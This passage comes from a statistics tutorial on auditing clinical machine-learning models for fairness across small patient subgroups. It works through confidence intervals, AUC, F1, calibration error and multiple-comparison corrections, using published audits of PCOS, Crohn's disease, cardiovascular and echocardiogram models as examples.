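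Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations, and the Agresti–Coull interval beyond that because it is simpler. They consider Clopper–Pearson wastefully wide unless an auditor needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95% when the true value is very close to 0 or 100%. With ten sick patients, a single miss gives an upper limit of 98.2%. If the true recall is just above that, the interval excludes it whenever the model misses anyone, and coverage drops to about 84%.

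*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a model flags one group more often than others. The test uses a Wald method if there are at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The PCOS model flagged 27 women in all, so every group in that audit would need the Bayesian method.

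All of these intervals assume that patients are independent. If a test set contains several scans per patient, the model may do well on all of one patient's scans and badly on all of another's, so each extra scan adds less information than a new patient would. Anglin adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of records per person and ρ measures how alike the results are within a person. For 100 scans from 20 patients, with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the scans carry about as much information as 71 independent ones and the interval should be about 18% wider. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few patients.

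### Intervals for the PCOS audit

The table applies the four methods to some of the counts recovered from the PCOS audit.

| Published figure | Count | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, under 25: 69.2% | 9 of 13 | 44% to 94% | 42% to 87% | 39% to 91% | 42% to 89% |
| Accuracy, 25–35: 90.9% | 60 of 66 | 84% to 98% | 82% to 96% | 81% to 97% | 82% to 96% |
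| Recall, under 25: 80.0% | 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% | 37% to 98% |
| Precision, no fast food: 54.5% | 6 of 11 | 25% to 84% | 28% to 79% | 23% to 83% | 27% to 80% |
| Precision, obese: 100% | 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% | 46% to 100% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for the 66 women aged 25 to 35. For the 13 women under 25, the three better methods differ by a few points, but the interval is about 45 points wide. The model's true accuracy in these younger women could be below 50% or nearly as high as its accuracy in the older group. Judging the gap between the groups requires an interval for the difference in accuracy, because overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

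The recall of 80% in women under 25 is almost uninformative. Given its Wilson interval, the model could miss more than half of the cases or hardly any.

### When a model makes no errors

The methods differ most on the perfect precision in obese women, with lower limits ranging from 29% to 46% if the Wald interval is excluded. With only three patients, each method's assumptions strongly affect the result. The choice of prior alone moves the lower limit from 40%, with the flat prior that Bowyer and colleagues use, to 46% with the Jeffreys prior. Brown and colleagues consider the ordinary Jeffreys limit too optimistic when there are no errors and suggest replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 29% here. By any of these limits, the model could be wrong about more than half of the obese women it flags.

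If a model makes no errors in a larger group of d patients, its true error rate is probably below 3/d, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The rule is based on how high the error rate e could be before a perfect result became unlikely. The probability of no errors is (1 − e)^d, and setting this to 5% gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/d). For large d this is close to 3/d, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

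| Patients, no errors | Rule of three | Exact upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

The rule works well for about 30 patients or more but is useless for three. It gives a one-sided 95% limit, which allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. The Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% in each direction, so its limit is somewhat more conservative, at about 3.7/d for large groups. The lowest plausible precision for 3 out of 3 is therefore 37% by the one-sided calculation and 29% by the two-sided.

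Many audits use the bootstrap instead of a formula. The auditor draws d patients at random from the d in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then computes the metric on the drawn patients, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval. The method is popular because it works for almost any metric, but it can only reuse patients already in the test set.

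When all 3 positive predictions are correct, every bootstrap resample has a precision of 100%, however many are drawn, so the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. André and colleagues warn that such single-point intervals are misleading because they hide the uncertainty about patients outside the sample. The bootstrap also does poorly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with ten patients, coverage for accuracy was typically 91% with the ordinary percentile bootstrap and 88% with BCa, a version designed to correct for bias and skew. The gap between these methods and the Wilson interval mattered only for samples of fewer than about 25.

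Anglin proposes adding one made-up success and one made-up failure before resampling. This turns 3 out of 3 into 4 out of 5 and gives an interval from 40% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations, such intervals consistently contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but no sample had fewer than ten cases. The Wilson interval is easier for a simple proportion because it needs no resampling, but the modified bootstrap is more useful for metrics without a simple formula.

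### When a model flags no one

Resampling all nine obese women, rather than only the three flagged ones, can also leave precision undefined. About 2.6% of resamples include none of the three flagged women, so precision is 0 divided by 0. The same can happen in a real test set, as it did with a model for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, trained a model to identify patients who would not respond to the drug infliximab, so a true positive is a non-responder whom the model flags. They compared its performance by age in a validation set of 97 patients. Their percentages imply the following counts.

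| Age | Patients | Non-responders | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 22 | 2 | 20 of 22 (91%) | 0 of 0 (undefined) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 16–40 | 71 | 19 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| 40 and over | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The model flagged none of the 22 patients under 16, so it missed both non-responders in this group. Its accuracy was still 91%, because the other 20 patients responded to the drug. A rule that predicted a response for every patient would have had the same accuracy. In patients aged 16 to 40, accuracy was 80%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model worked better in children.

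The recall of zero in children is weak evidence of poor performance because it comes from only two non-responders. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 of 2 runs from 0 to 84%. If the model's true recall in children were 53%, the same as its observed recall in patients aged 16 to 40, it would still miss both non-responders 22% of the time. The model gave both non-responders higher predicted risks than all 20 responders, as the AUC of 1.000 implies, but neither risk reached the threshold.

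Jiang and colleagues put a dash in their table where precision is undefined. This is better than entering a zero, because a precision of 0% would mean that every alarm was false, when in fact there were no alarms. But if an auditor compares precision only across the groups that have a value, the group in which the model flagged no one disappears from the comparison. Reporting the number of flagged patients next to each precision figure avoids this.

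A minimum group size doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup audits that calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy and recall and lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size. A minimum of 20 patients would keep the under-16 group, even though the denominator is two for its recall and zero for its precision. Auditors who want a cutoff should apply it to each metric's denominator.

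By contrast, the model has perfect accuracy, precision and recall in the group aged 40 and over. All four patients were non-responders and the model flagged all of them, so each metric is 4/4. These are one result reported three times, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 40% to 100%. The false positive rate is undefined because the group has no responders, so the model could simply be flagging everyone aged 40 and over. Jiang and colleagues cite the size of this group as a reason to draw no definite conclusions about fairness, and describe their subgroup results as hypotheses to test in larger cohorts.

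## AUC, F1 and calibration in small groups

Accuracy, precision and recall reduce each patient's risk score to a yes or no. Some auditors therefore prefer metrics that use the scores themselves. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, cites advice to use metrics such as AUC when minority groups are especially small. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) makes the AUC gap between groups its main fairness metric because AUC needs no threshold. AUC varies less by chance than recall, but both depend on the same few sick patients.

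### AUC as a count of pairs

To compute AUC, the auditor pairs every diseased patient in the group with every healthy one and counts the pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score. A tie counts as half. With n₁ diseased and n₀ healthy patients,

AUC = correctly ordered pairs/(n₁ × n₀)

The 13 women under 25 in the PCOS audit include 5 with the disorder and 8 without, which makes 40 pairs. Because the pairs overlap, they don't provide more evidence than the 13 patients do. Each woman with PCOS appears in eight pairs, so a very low score for one of these women can lower the AUC by 20 points.

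The perfect AUC in children with Crohn's disease also came from 40 pairs, formed by 2 non-responders and 20 responders. If scores follow bell curves of equal width in both classes, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would still order all 40 pairs correctly in about one sample in ten.

The variance of AUC is roughly V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients. V₁ is the variance, across diseased patients, of the share of healthy patients each one outranks. V₀ is the variance, across healthy patients, of the share of diseased patients who outrank each one. The rarer class usually contributes the larger term, and adding patients to the other class can't reduce that term. The table uses the same bell-curve assumption.

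| Diseased | Healthy | Standard error at a true AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 90 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.044 |

Adding 900 healthy patients to the second row barely reduces the standard error of the AUC, but adding ten diseased patients cuts it by a quarter. A recall of 80% among ten diseased patients has a standard error of 0.126, so AUC is less noisy than recall, though still noisy.

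### Intervals for a near-perfect AUC

The usual interval for AUC, DeLong's, estimates the variances V₁ and V₀ from the test set. If every diseased patient scores higher than every healthy one, both estimates are zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does at 100%. Sutariya and Petersen note that DeLong's interval has very poor coverage in such cases and in small groups. Their toolbox, meval, switches to Newcombe's method when a group has 50 patients or fewer or an AUC of 1. Newcombe's method applies the Wilson interval's approach to AUC, and for the children with Crohn's disease it gives an interval of 0.58 to 1.00.

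The bootstrap fails here, as it did for the perfect precision in obese women. Resamples can also miss a rare class entirely. About 12% of resamples from those 22 children would include no non-responder, leaving AUC undefined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) skips resamples that contain only one class. When there are few patients, meval instead samples diseased and healthy patients separately, so every resample includes both.

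*Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* (Adekoya, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 61 patients from the Cleveland heart disease dataset and reports an AUC of 1.00 for women and for the youngest of three age bands. It doesn't give group sizes or confidence intervals, but its other percentages imply that 7 of 20 or 21 women had heart disease, as did 5 of 20 or 21 patients in the youngest band. With those counts, Newcombe's method gives intervals of about 0.78 to 1.00 for the women and 0.75 to 1.00 for the youngest band. Both intervals include the AUCs reported for men (0.95) and for the oldest band (0.85).

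Adekoya and colleagues attribute the near-perfect values to small subgroups and advise caution. They also write that AUC varied by less than 5% across subgroups, but their own table shows larger differences. The counts behind the table match the overall accuracy of XGBoost, one of the two models they combined, not that of the combined model.

An AUC just below 1 can look more certain than it is. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (Khatibi, 2026) audits a model that predicts death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. For the 63 patients aged 40 to 50, the AUC was 0.969, with a bootstrap interval of 0.923 to 1.000. Only 11 of them died, so the AUC is based on 572 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the model ranked about 18 of those pairs in the wrong order. If the patient it ranked safest had also died, the AUC would have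 fallen to 0.89. Newcombe's method gives a wider interval than the bootstrap, 0.84 to 0.99.

The four age groups in Khatibi's table add up to 357 patients, but the test set had 380. Khatibi set a minimum group size, so the missing 23 may be patients under 40. If so, the audit provides no evidence about them.

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. In terms of counts,

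F1 = 2 × true positives/(2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For women under 25 in the PCOS audit, F1 is 8/12, or 67%. It would have been 77% if the model had caught the one case it missed, and 55% if it had missed one more.

F1 ignores true negatives, so only 8 of these 13 women affect it. If s is the share of those eight who are true positives, F1 = 2s/(1 + s). Here s is 4 of 8, with Wilson limits of 21.5% and 78.5%, which correspond to F1 values of 35% and 88%. That interval is 53 points wide, hardly narrower than the intervals for precision (59 points) and recall (58 points) in the same group. F1 combines precision and recall, but both depend on the same four true positives, so F1 is unstable too.

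Baygin and colleagues point out that F1 also changes with prevalence and with which class is called positive. A larger group wouldn't fix either weakness. Across the whole PCOS test set, the same predictions give an F1 of 76% for detecting the disorder and 92% for detecting its absence.

Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 metrics by two criteria. A metric should have its best expected value when the model gives the correct probabilities, and it should either measure purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of different errors. In the published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence* (2025), F1 was the only metric that met neither criterion.

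### Calibration error

Calibration matters most when doctors act on the predicted risk itself. A review of fertility models, *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), describes calibration as a better test than AUC of whether a model serves each subgroup, partly because AUC also depends on how widely risk varies within the group. None of the 48 studies it appraised reported calibration by subgroup.

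The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who turned out to have the disease. For a group of n patients, with n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |observed rate in bin b − average predicted risk in bin b|

The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling out, but it also turns chance variation into apparent miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds five patients, each with a predicted and true risk of 20%. Their observed rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and it will differ from 20% by 13 percentage points on average, even though the predictions are correct.

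The next table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose patients fall evenly into ten bins, with risks of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

| Patients in group | Average ECE, perfect calibration |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 |

A minority group of 100 would therefore look four times as badly calibrated as a majority of 1,600, even if the model were equally well calibrated for both. For this reason, Sutariya and Petersen consider ECE unsuitable for comparing subgroups. Their toolbox offers a debiased calibration error, which corrects for the error expected by chance. *KAISEN* addresses a separate problem, the choice of bins, by calculating ECE with bins of equal width and again with bins of equal numbers of patients, then checking whether the two results agree.

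In Khatibi's study, patients aged 40 to 50 were the smallest of the four age groups but had the lowest ECE, 0.047. Small samples bias ECE upward, but less so when most predictions are close to 0 or 1, as they may be in a model with such a high AUC. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.012 to 0.106, so calibration in this group could be the best or the worst of the four.

### The calibration slope

The calibration slope can be calculated without bins. The auditor converts each predicted risk p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

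Khatibi reports a calibration slope of 0.233 for ages 40 to 50. If the regression's intercept were zero, predicted risks of 5% and 95% would mean actual risks of about 33% and 67%. The study gives no interval for the slope. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model with the same AUC were tested on 63 patients, of whom 11 die. If log-odds follow bell curves, the slope's standard error would be roughly 0.3, so slopes from 0.4 to 1.6 would be unremarkable.

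Exaggerated predictions stretch the log-odds, which shrinks the slope and its standard error by the same factor. For younger patients, the slope is 0.233, with a standard error of about 0.07 and an interval of about 0.09 to 0.38. The interval excludes 1 but includes the slopes for the whole test set (0.305) and the other three age groups (0.291 to 0.348). There is clear evidence of a problem with the slope at every age, but little evidence of one specific to younger patients.

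Khatibi nevertheless describes the overall slope as mild overconfidence and finds no severe distortion in any subgroup. The isotonic regression that Khatibi used to turn scores into probabilities may explain why the slopes are so low while the ECE is modest. Isotonic regression can assign risks of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Software has to replace these risks with values slightly above 0 or below 1, and the slope can depend heavily on which values it uses.

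### Ranking within a group and across groups

A group's AUC only measures how the model ranks that group's members against one another, even with unlimited patients. In this invented example, two groups have very different scores.

| | Scores of diseased patients | Scores of healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.10 |

The AUC is 1.00 in both groups, but a threshold of 0.60 would flag every diseased patient in group A and none in group B. A clinic that had room for only four patients and admitted those with the highest scores would take the healthy members of group A before the diseased members of group B.

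Sutariya and Petersen found a similar but much milder problem when they audited a chest X-ray model. Specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC didn't, because the same threshold put the groups at different points on similar ROC curves. In the Cleveland data, the model ranked women perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but missed two of the seven women with heart disease because their scores fell below the threshold.

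Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a cross-group AUC, which compares diseased patients from one group with healthy patients from another. In the invented example, it is 1 when group A's diseased patients are compared with group B's healthy ones, and 0 when group B's diseased patients are compared with group A's healthy ones. Their own example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. After the news organisation ProPublica found unequal error rates, the tool's maker defended the scores by citing equal AUCs within racial groups.

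With k groups, an auditor has to read k² such figures. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a single group-level AUC, which counts every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the group. The paper also defines a group-level version of the concordance index, a relative of AUC that measures how often patients who fell ill sooner had higher scores.

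They applied both to the PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. The test set included 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
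| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group figures for race and ethnicity are nearly equal, but the group-level ones are not. The equations do worst for Asian and Hispanic patients by group-level AUC but best for them by group-level concordance. The reverse is true for patients with public insurance. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns related but not identical and don't explain why they conflict. Fewer than 2% of patients had an event, so both measures mostly compare a patient who had an event with one who didn't, and their definitions alone seem unlikely to account for the conflict. The results support looking beyond within-group AUC, but they don't show which patients PREVENT ranks badly.

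A group-level AUC also mixes two kinds of error that can offset each other. If a model scores a group too low, its sick members rank too low against healthy outsiders, but sick outsiders correctly outrank its healthy members more often. In the invented example, the group-level AUC is 0.67 for both A and B, although the model favours A at every step. The cross-group figures show which group it favours. Small groups remain a problem for all these measures, and Wang and colleagues warn that their own measures are highly uncertain for a small group even if the whole test set is large.

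### Why group AUCs don't average to the overall AUC

Overall accuracy is always an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their size. Statisticians call such a metric collapsible. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) explains that AUC isn't collapsible because it is defined on pairs of patients and has no value for a single patient. The overall AUC includes pairs of patients from different groups, which no group's own AUC counts. In the invented example, the overall AUC is 12/16, or 0.75, although both groups have an AUC of 1.00.

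The overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC of every group. Suppose 80 of 100 older patients have a disease and 20 of 100 younger ones do, and a model gives all older patients one score and all younger patients a lower one. Everyone within an age group has the same score, so both groups have an AUC of 0.50. Across all 200 patients the AUC is 0.80, because most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient consist of a sick older patient and a healthy younger one. An auditor who compared each group with the whole test set would find a gap of 0.30 for both groups, but neither gap would mean that the model performed worse for one age group than for the other.

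The overall ECE can also hide miscalibration within subgroups. If a model gives every patient a risk of 30%, but the true rates are 40% in one half of the patients and 20% in the other, the overall ECE is zero with enough data, while the ECE within each half is 0.10.

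## Comparing many groups without mistaking noise for a gap

The PCOS model correctly classified 69.2% of women under 25 and 90.9% of women aged 25 to 35. The 21.7 percentage point gap between them has its own uncertainty.

### An interval for the difference

If two groups contain different patients, chance affects each group independently and the variances add up:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/d₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/d₂)

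For 9 correct of 13 and 60 correct of 66, the standard error of the gap is 13.3 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from −4 to 48 points. This formula has the same weakness in small groups as the Wald interval for a single proportion. Newcombe's interval for a difference, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals, runs from 1 to 49 points. The first interval includes zero and the second barely excludes it, but both allow anything from almost no gap to one of nearly 50 points.

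Many readers check whether two groups' separate confidence intervals overlap instead of testing the difference directly. Wang, in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, calls this a trap. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but a test at the 5% level requires a gap of only 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. With equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors and the test 2.8, so the overlap rule is equivalent to testing at a level of about 0.6%.

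In the PCOS audit, precision was 6 of 11 for women who didn't eat fast food and 15 of 16 for those who did. The Wilson intervals for the two groups overlap (28% to 79% and 72% to 99%), but Newcombe's interval for the difference, 6 to 66 points, excludes zero.

### Fisher's exact test and shuffled labels

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model works equally well in both groups. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

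Fisher's exact test suits small counts because it needs no bell curve. The model misclassified 10 of the 79 women in the two age groups. If age made no difference, those ten errors would fall on the women at random, and the number falling on the 13 younger women would have these probabilities:

| Errors among the 13 women under 25 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 33.4% |
| 2 | 31.1% |
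| 3 | 15.5% |
| 4 (observed) | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 6 or more | 0.1% |

The usual two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those outcomes are four or more errors, which gives a p-value of 0.054. Zero errors, the extreme result in the other direction, is left out because it is more likely than the observed outcome. For the fast-food gap in precision, the test is based on how 6 false positives would fall by chance among 27 flagged women, and p is 0.027.

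Fisher's test is conservative in small groups because its p-value can take only a few values. With ten errors in these two age groups, the next possible p-value below 0.054 is 0.009, so a test at the 5% level would give a false positive only 0.9% of the time. A common adjustment, the mid-P value, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.031. An author could therefore report this gap as significant or not by choosing the method, even though the evidence is the same and is moderate at best.

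A permutation test estimates the p-value by shuffling the group labels among the patients thousands of times and recomputing the gap each time. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. For the two comparisons above, using every possible shuffle gives exactly the p-values of Fisher's test. Shuffling also works for AUC and other metrics that have no simple table of counts.

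When an auditor compares recall, shuffling group labels among all patients would change how many sick patients each group has, so *KAISEN* shuffles the labels separately among patients with the disease and patients without it. If patients have several scans each, the auditor has to shuffle labels by patient rather than by scan.

Plain shuffling also tests whether the groups are alike in every respect that affects the metric, which is a stronger claim than equal performance. Two groups can have the same true AUC but differ in how widely their scores vary, and the test may then reject equal performance too often. Sutariya and Petersen use a studentized version in their toolbox, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error in every shuffle. This makes the test approximately valid for equal performance on the metric when groups are large.

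### Thirty comparisons

The fast-food gap, which looks like a finding with a p-value of 0.027, is one of 30 comparisons in the PCOS audit. Age and weight have three categories each, which gives three pairs of groups per trait, and the other four traits have one pair each. The audit compares each of these ten pairs on three metrics.

If the model worked equally well in every group, 30 tests with a true error rate of 5% would produce 1.5 false alarms on average. If the tests were also independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Fisher's test is conservative, so it would produce fewer, but a single p-value of 0.027 among 30 is still unremarkable.

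The table shows the five smallest p-values from Fisher's test on the recovered counts. The last column gives the Benjamini–Hochberg limit explained below.

| Comparison | Metric | Counts | p | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food, no fast food | Precision | 15 of 16, 6 of 11 | 0.027 | 0.0017 |
| 25–35, under 25 | Accuracy | 60 of 66, 9 of 13 | 0.054 | 0.0033 |
| Over 35, under 25 | Accuracy | 26 of 29, 9 of 13 | 0.18 | 0.0050 |
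| Normal weight, overweight | Accuracy | 60 of 66, 27 of 33 | 0.21 | 0.0067 |
| 25–35, under 25 | Precision | 13 of 15, 4 of 7 | 0.27 | 0.0083 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/30, or 0.0017, which keeps the probability of one or more false alarms at or below 5%. None of the 30 p-values comes close. For the age gap to pass, six of the ten errors, rather than four, would have to be among the 13 younger women. Holm's version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

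The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the tolerated rate. The comparisons with the k smallest p-values count as findings. No comparison in the PCOS audit qualifies with q at 5% or 10%.

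Wang suggests naming in advance the few comparisons that would lead to action, correcting only for those, and treating everything else as exploratory until new data confirm it. This loses less statistical power than correcting for every comparison the software reports. If Khan and Tabassum had named only the fast-food gap in precision before looking, its p-value of 0.027 would have needed no correction, though differences in prevalence might still explain the gap.

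### What overlapping splits do to the corrections

The 30 comparisons aren't independent, because they all group the same 13 errors in different ways. This overlap doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur in the same audit. Many audits would have none, and an unlucky one would have several that seem to confirm one another.

Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any kind of dependence, but the correction is too strict when tests overlap. If all 30 tests were copies of the same test, no correction would be necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg is less safe because, as Wang notes, it is most reliable when tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons that share patients in complicated ways may have neither. Benjamini–Yekutieli, a more conservative variant, holds under any dependence. For m tests, it divides the Benjamini–Hochberg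 limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4 for 30 tests.

An auditor with the individual records can account for the overlap directly. For the ten accuracy comparisons, the auditor would keep each woman's traits together, shuffle the 13 errors among the 108 women, and note the smallest of the ten p-values in each shuffle. The auditor would then compare the observed p-value of 0.054 with the distribution of those smallest values. Readers of the published table can't do this, because it doesn't show which combination of groups each woman belongs to.

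### Comparisons that nobody counts

A multiple-comparisons correction accounts only for the comparisons the auditor reports. If an auditor tries several age bands and reports only the one with the clearest gap, the correction leaves out the rest.

Khan and Tabassum justify their age bands by calling ages 25 to 35 the peak period for diagnosis. A cutoff at 24 or 26 would fit that reasoning almost as well. The ages of the misclassified women aren't public, but a small shift in the cutoff could change the p-value substantially. If a lower cutoff moved one misclassified woman out of the youngest group, the counts would be 9 of 12 and 60 of 67, and p would rise from 0.054 to 0.17. If a higher cutoff moved one in, the counts would be 9 of 14 and 60 of 65, and p would fall to 0.013.

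The choice of comparison group has a similar effect. The p-value for the under-25s is 0.054 when they are compared with women aged 25 to 35, and 0.049 when they are compared with all 95 older women, of whom the model classified 86 correctly. Either comparison is acceptable, but an auditor who chooses between them after seeing both results is more likely to report a gap that is only noise. The same applies to choosing the metric, risk threshold or model version, and to merging small groups.

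Sutariya and Petersen call the practice of choosing subgroups to test after seeing the results HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Their toolbox reduces the temptation by comparing each group with a fixed opposite. With 15 groups, this takes 15 tests per metric, against 105 for all pairs. With three groups, both approaches take three tests. For combinations of traits, the opposite excludes people who have only some of the traits. Their example compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out older women and younger men.

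### Scans from three patients

In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) audited two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. Their data came from a Boston hospital and had three predefined test sets, each with 120 scans. Every set included at least 100 scans from white patients but only four or five from Black patients, six or seven from Asian patients and three to eight from Latino patients.

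One of the models, SAMIL, sorts scans into three grades of severity. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each grade, was 33%, 83% and 67% for Black patients in the three test sets. The bootstrap interval for Black patients ran from 0 to 100%, compared with 63% to 84% for white patients. Even with about 50 to 70 scans for each sex, the difference between men and women reversed. SAMIL scored 89% for women and 60% for men in the first test set, then 71% for women and 76% for men in the second.

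Feeney and colleagues found no significant differences, even before applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They conclude that the data provide insufficient evidence that the models work in these groups, which is more careful than declaring the models fair.

Some of their intervals are nevertheless suspect. The second model, PanEcho, had an AUC of 1.00 for Black patients in all three test sets, but the average over bootstrap resamples was 0.82, with an interval from 0 to 1. Any resample that included both healthy and sick patients should also have had an AUC of 1.00. Most likely, the calculation counted resamples with only healthy or only sick patients as zero. The interval doesn't measure the true uncertainty, which is still very large.

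### A disparity in half of all comparisons

In *Evaluating and Reducing Subgroup Disparity in AI Models*, Libin, Treitler and colleagues set out to measure how common subgroup disparities are. They used survey data on 9,935 American children to predict COVID-19 test results. They trained five kinds of model on ten random splits of the data, 50 models in all, and computed each model's AUC in 12 small subgroups. AUC was lower in the subgroup than in all children in 50.7% of comparisons, and they describe disparity as prevalent.

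The study counted any subgroup AUC below the overall AUC as a disparity. If the models worked equally well in every subgroup, this would happen by chance about half the time. With 50 models and twelve subgroups, there were 600 comparisons, so we would expect about 300 disparities by chance. The study found about 304, or 50.7%. Even 600 independent coin tosses would typically miss 50% by two percentage points, and these comparisons are far from independent. The result is therefore what we would expect from models with no disparities.

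The gaps are also about as large as chance would produce. They ranged from 0.41 in one direction to 0.29 in the other, with an average of 0.01. Each test set contained a tenth of the children, including about 23 non-citizens, of whom perhaps six had tested positive. With so few, an AUC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.14, which is close to the standard deviation of 0.13 in the non-citizens' AUCs across the 50 models.

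Libin and colleagues acknowledge that random effects explain part of the prevalence. They rely more on paired t-tests, which found significantly lower AUCs in four subgroups: non-citizens, Native American children, Black children and children in merely good health. But a t-test assumes that the 50 models are independent. The five models from each split were tested on the same children, and all ten splits drew on the same 234 non-citizens. If the differences vary about as much as the AUCs, the gap of 0.05 for non-citizens would have a standard error of 0.018 with 50 independent models. Counting only the ten splits raises the standard error to 0.041, and the gap is no longer significant.

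The result for Native American children may have the wrong sign. The table lists them as worse off by 0.05, but their average AUC was 0.67, while the average for all children ranged from 0.58 to 0.64 across the five kinds of model.

Libin and colleagues then tested synthetic training data as a remedy, but they selected the cases after measuring the gaps. They chose two subgroups with significant gaps and evaluated only the models that showed a gap in them. Synthetic data narrowed the gap in 57.7% of cases, which is consistent with 15 of 26 (Wilson interval 39% to 74%). The reported average improvement, from a gap of 0.08 to 0.05, covers only the cases that improved, so a remedy with no effect could produce similar figures.

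### Why the largest gap comes out too large

Auditors comparing many groups often reduce the results to a single number, such as the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's. This difference can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. When the true accuracies are equal, chance can only push it above zero.

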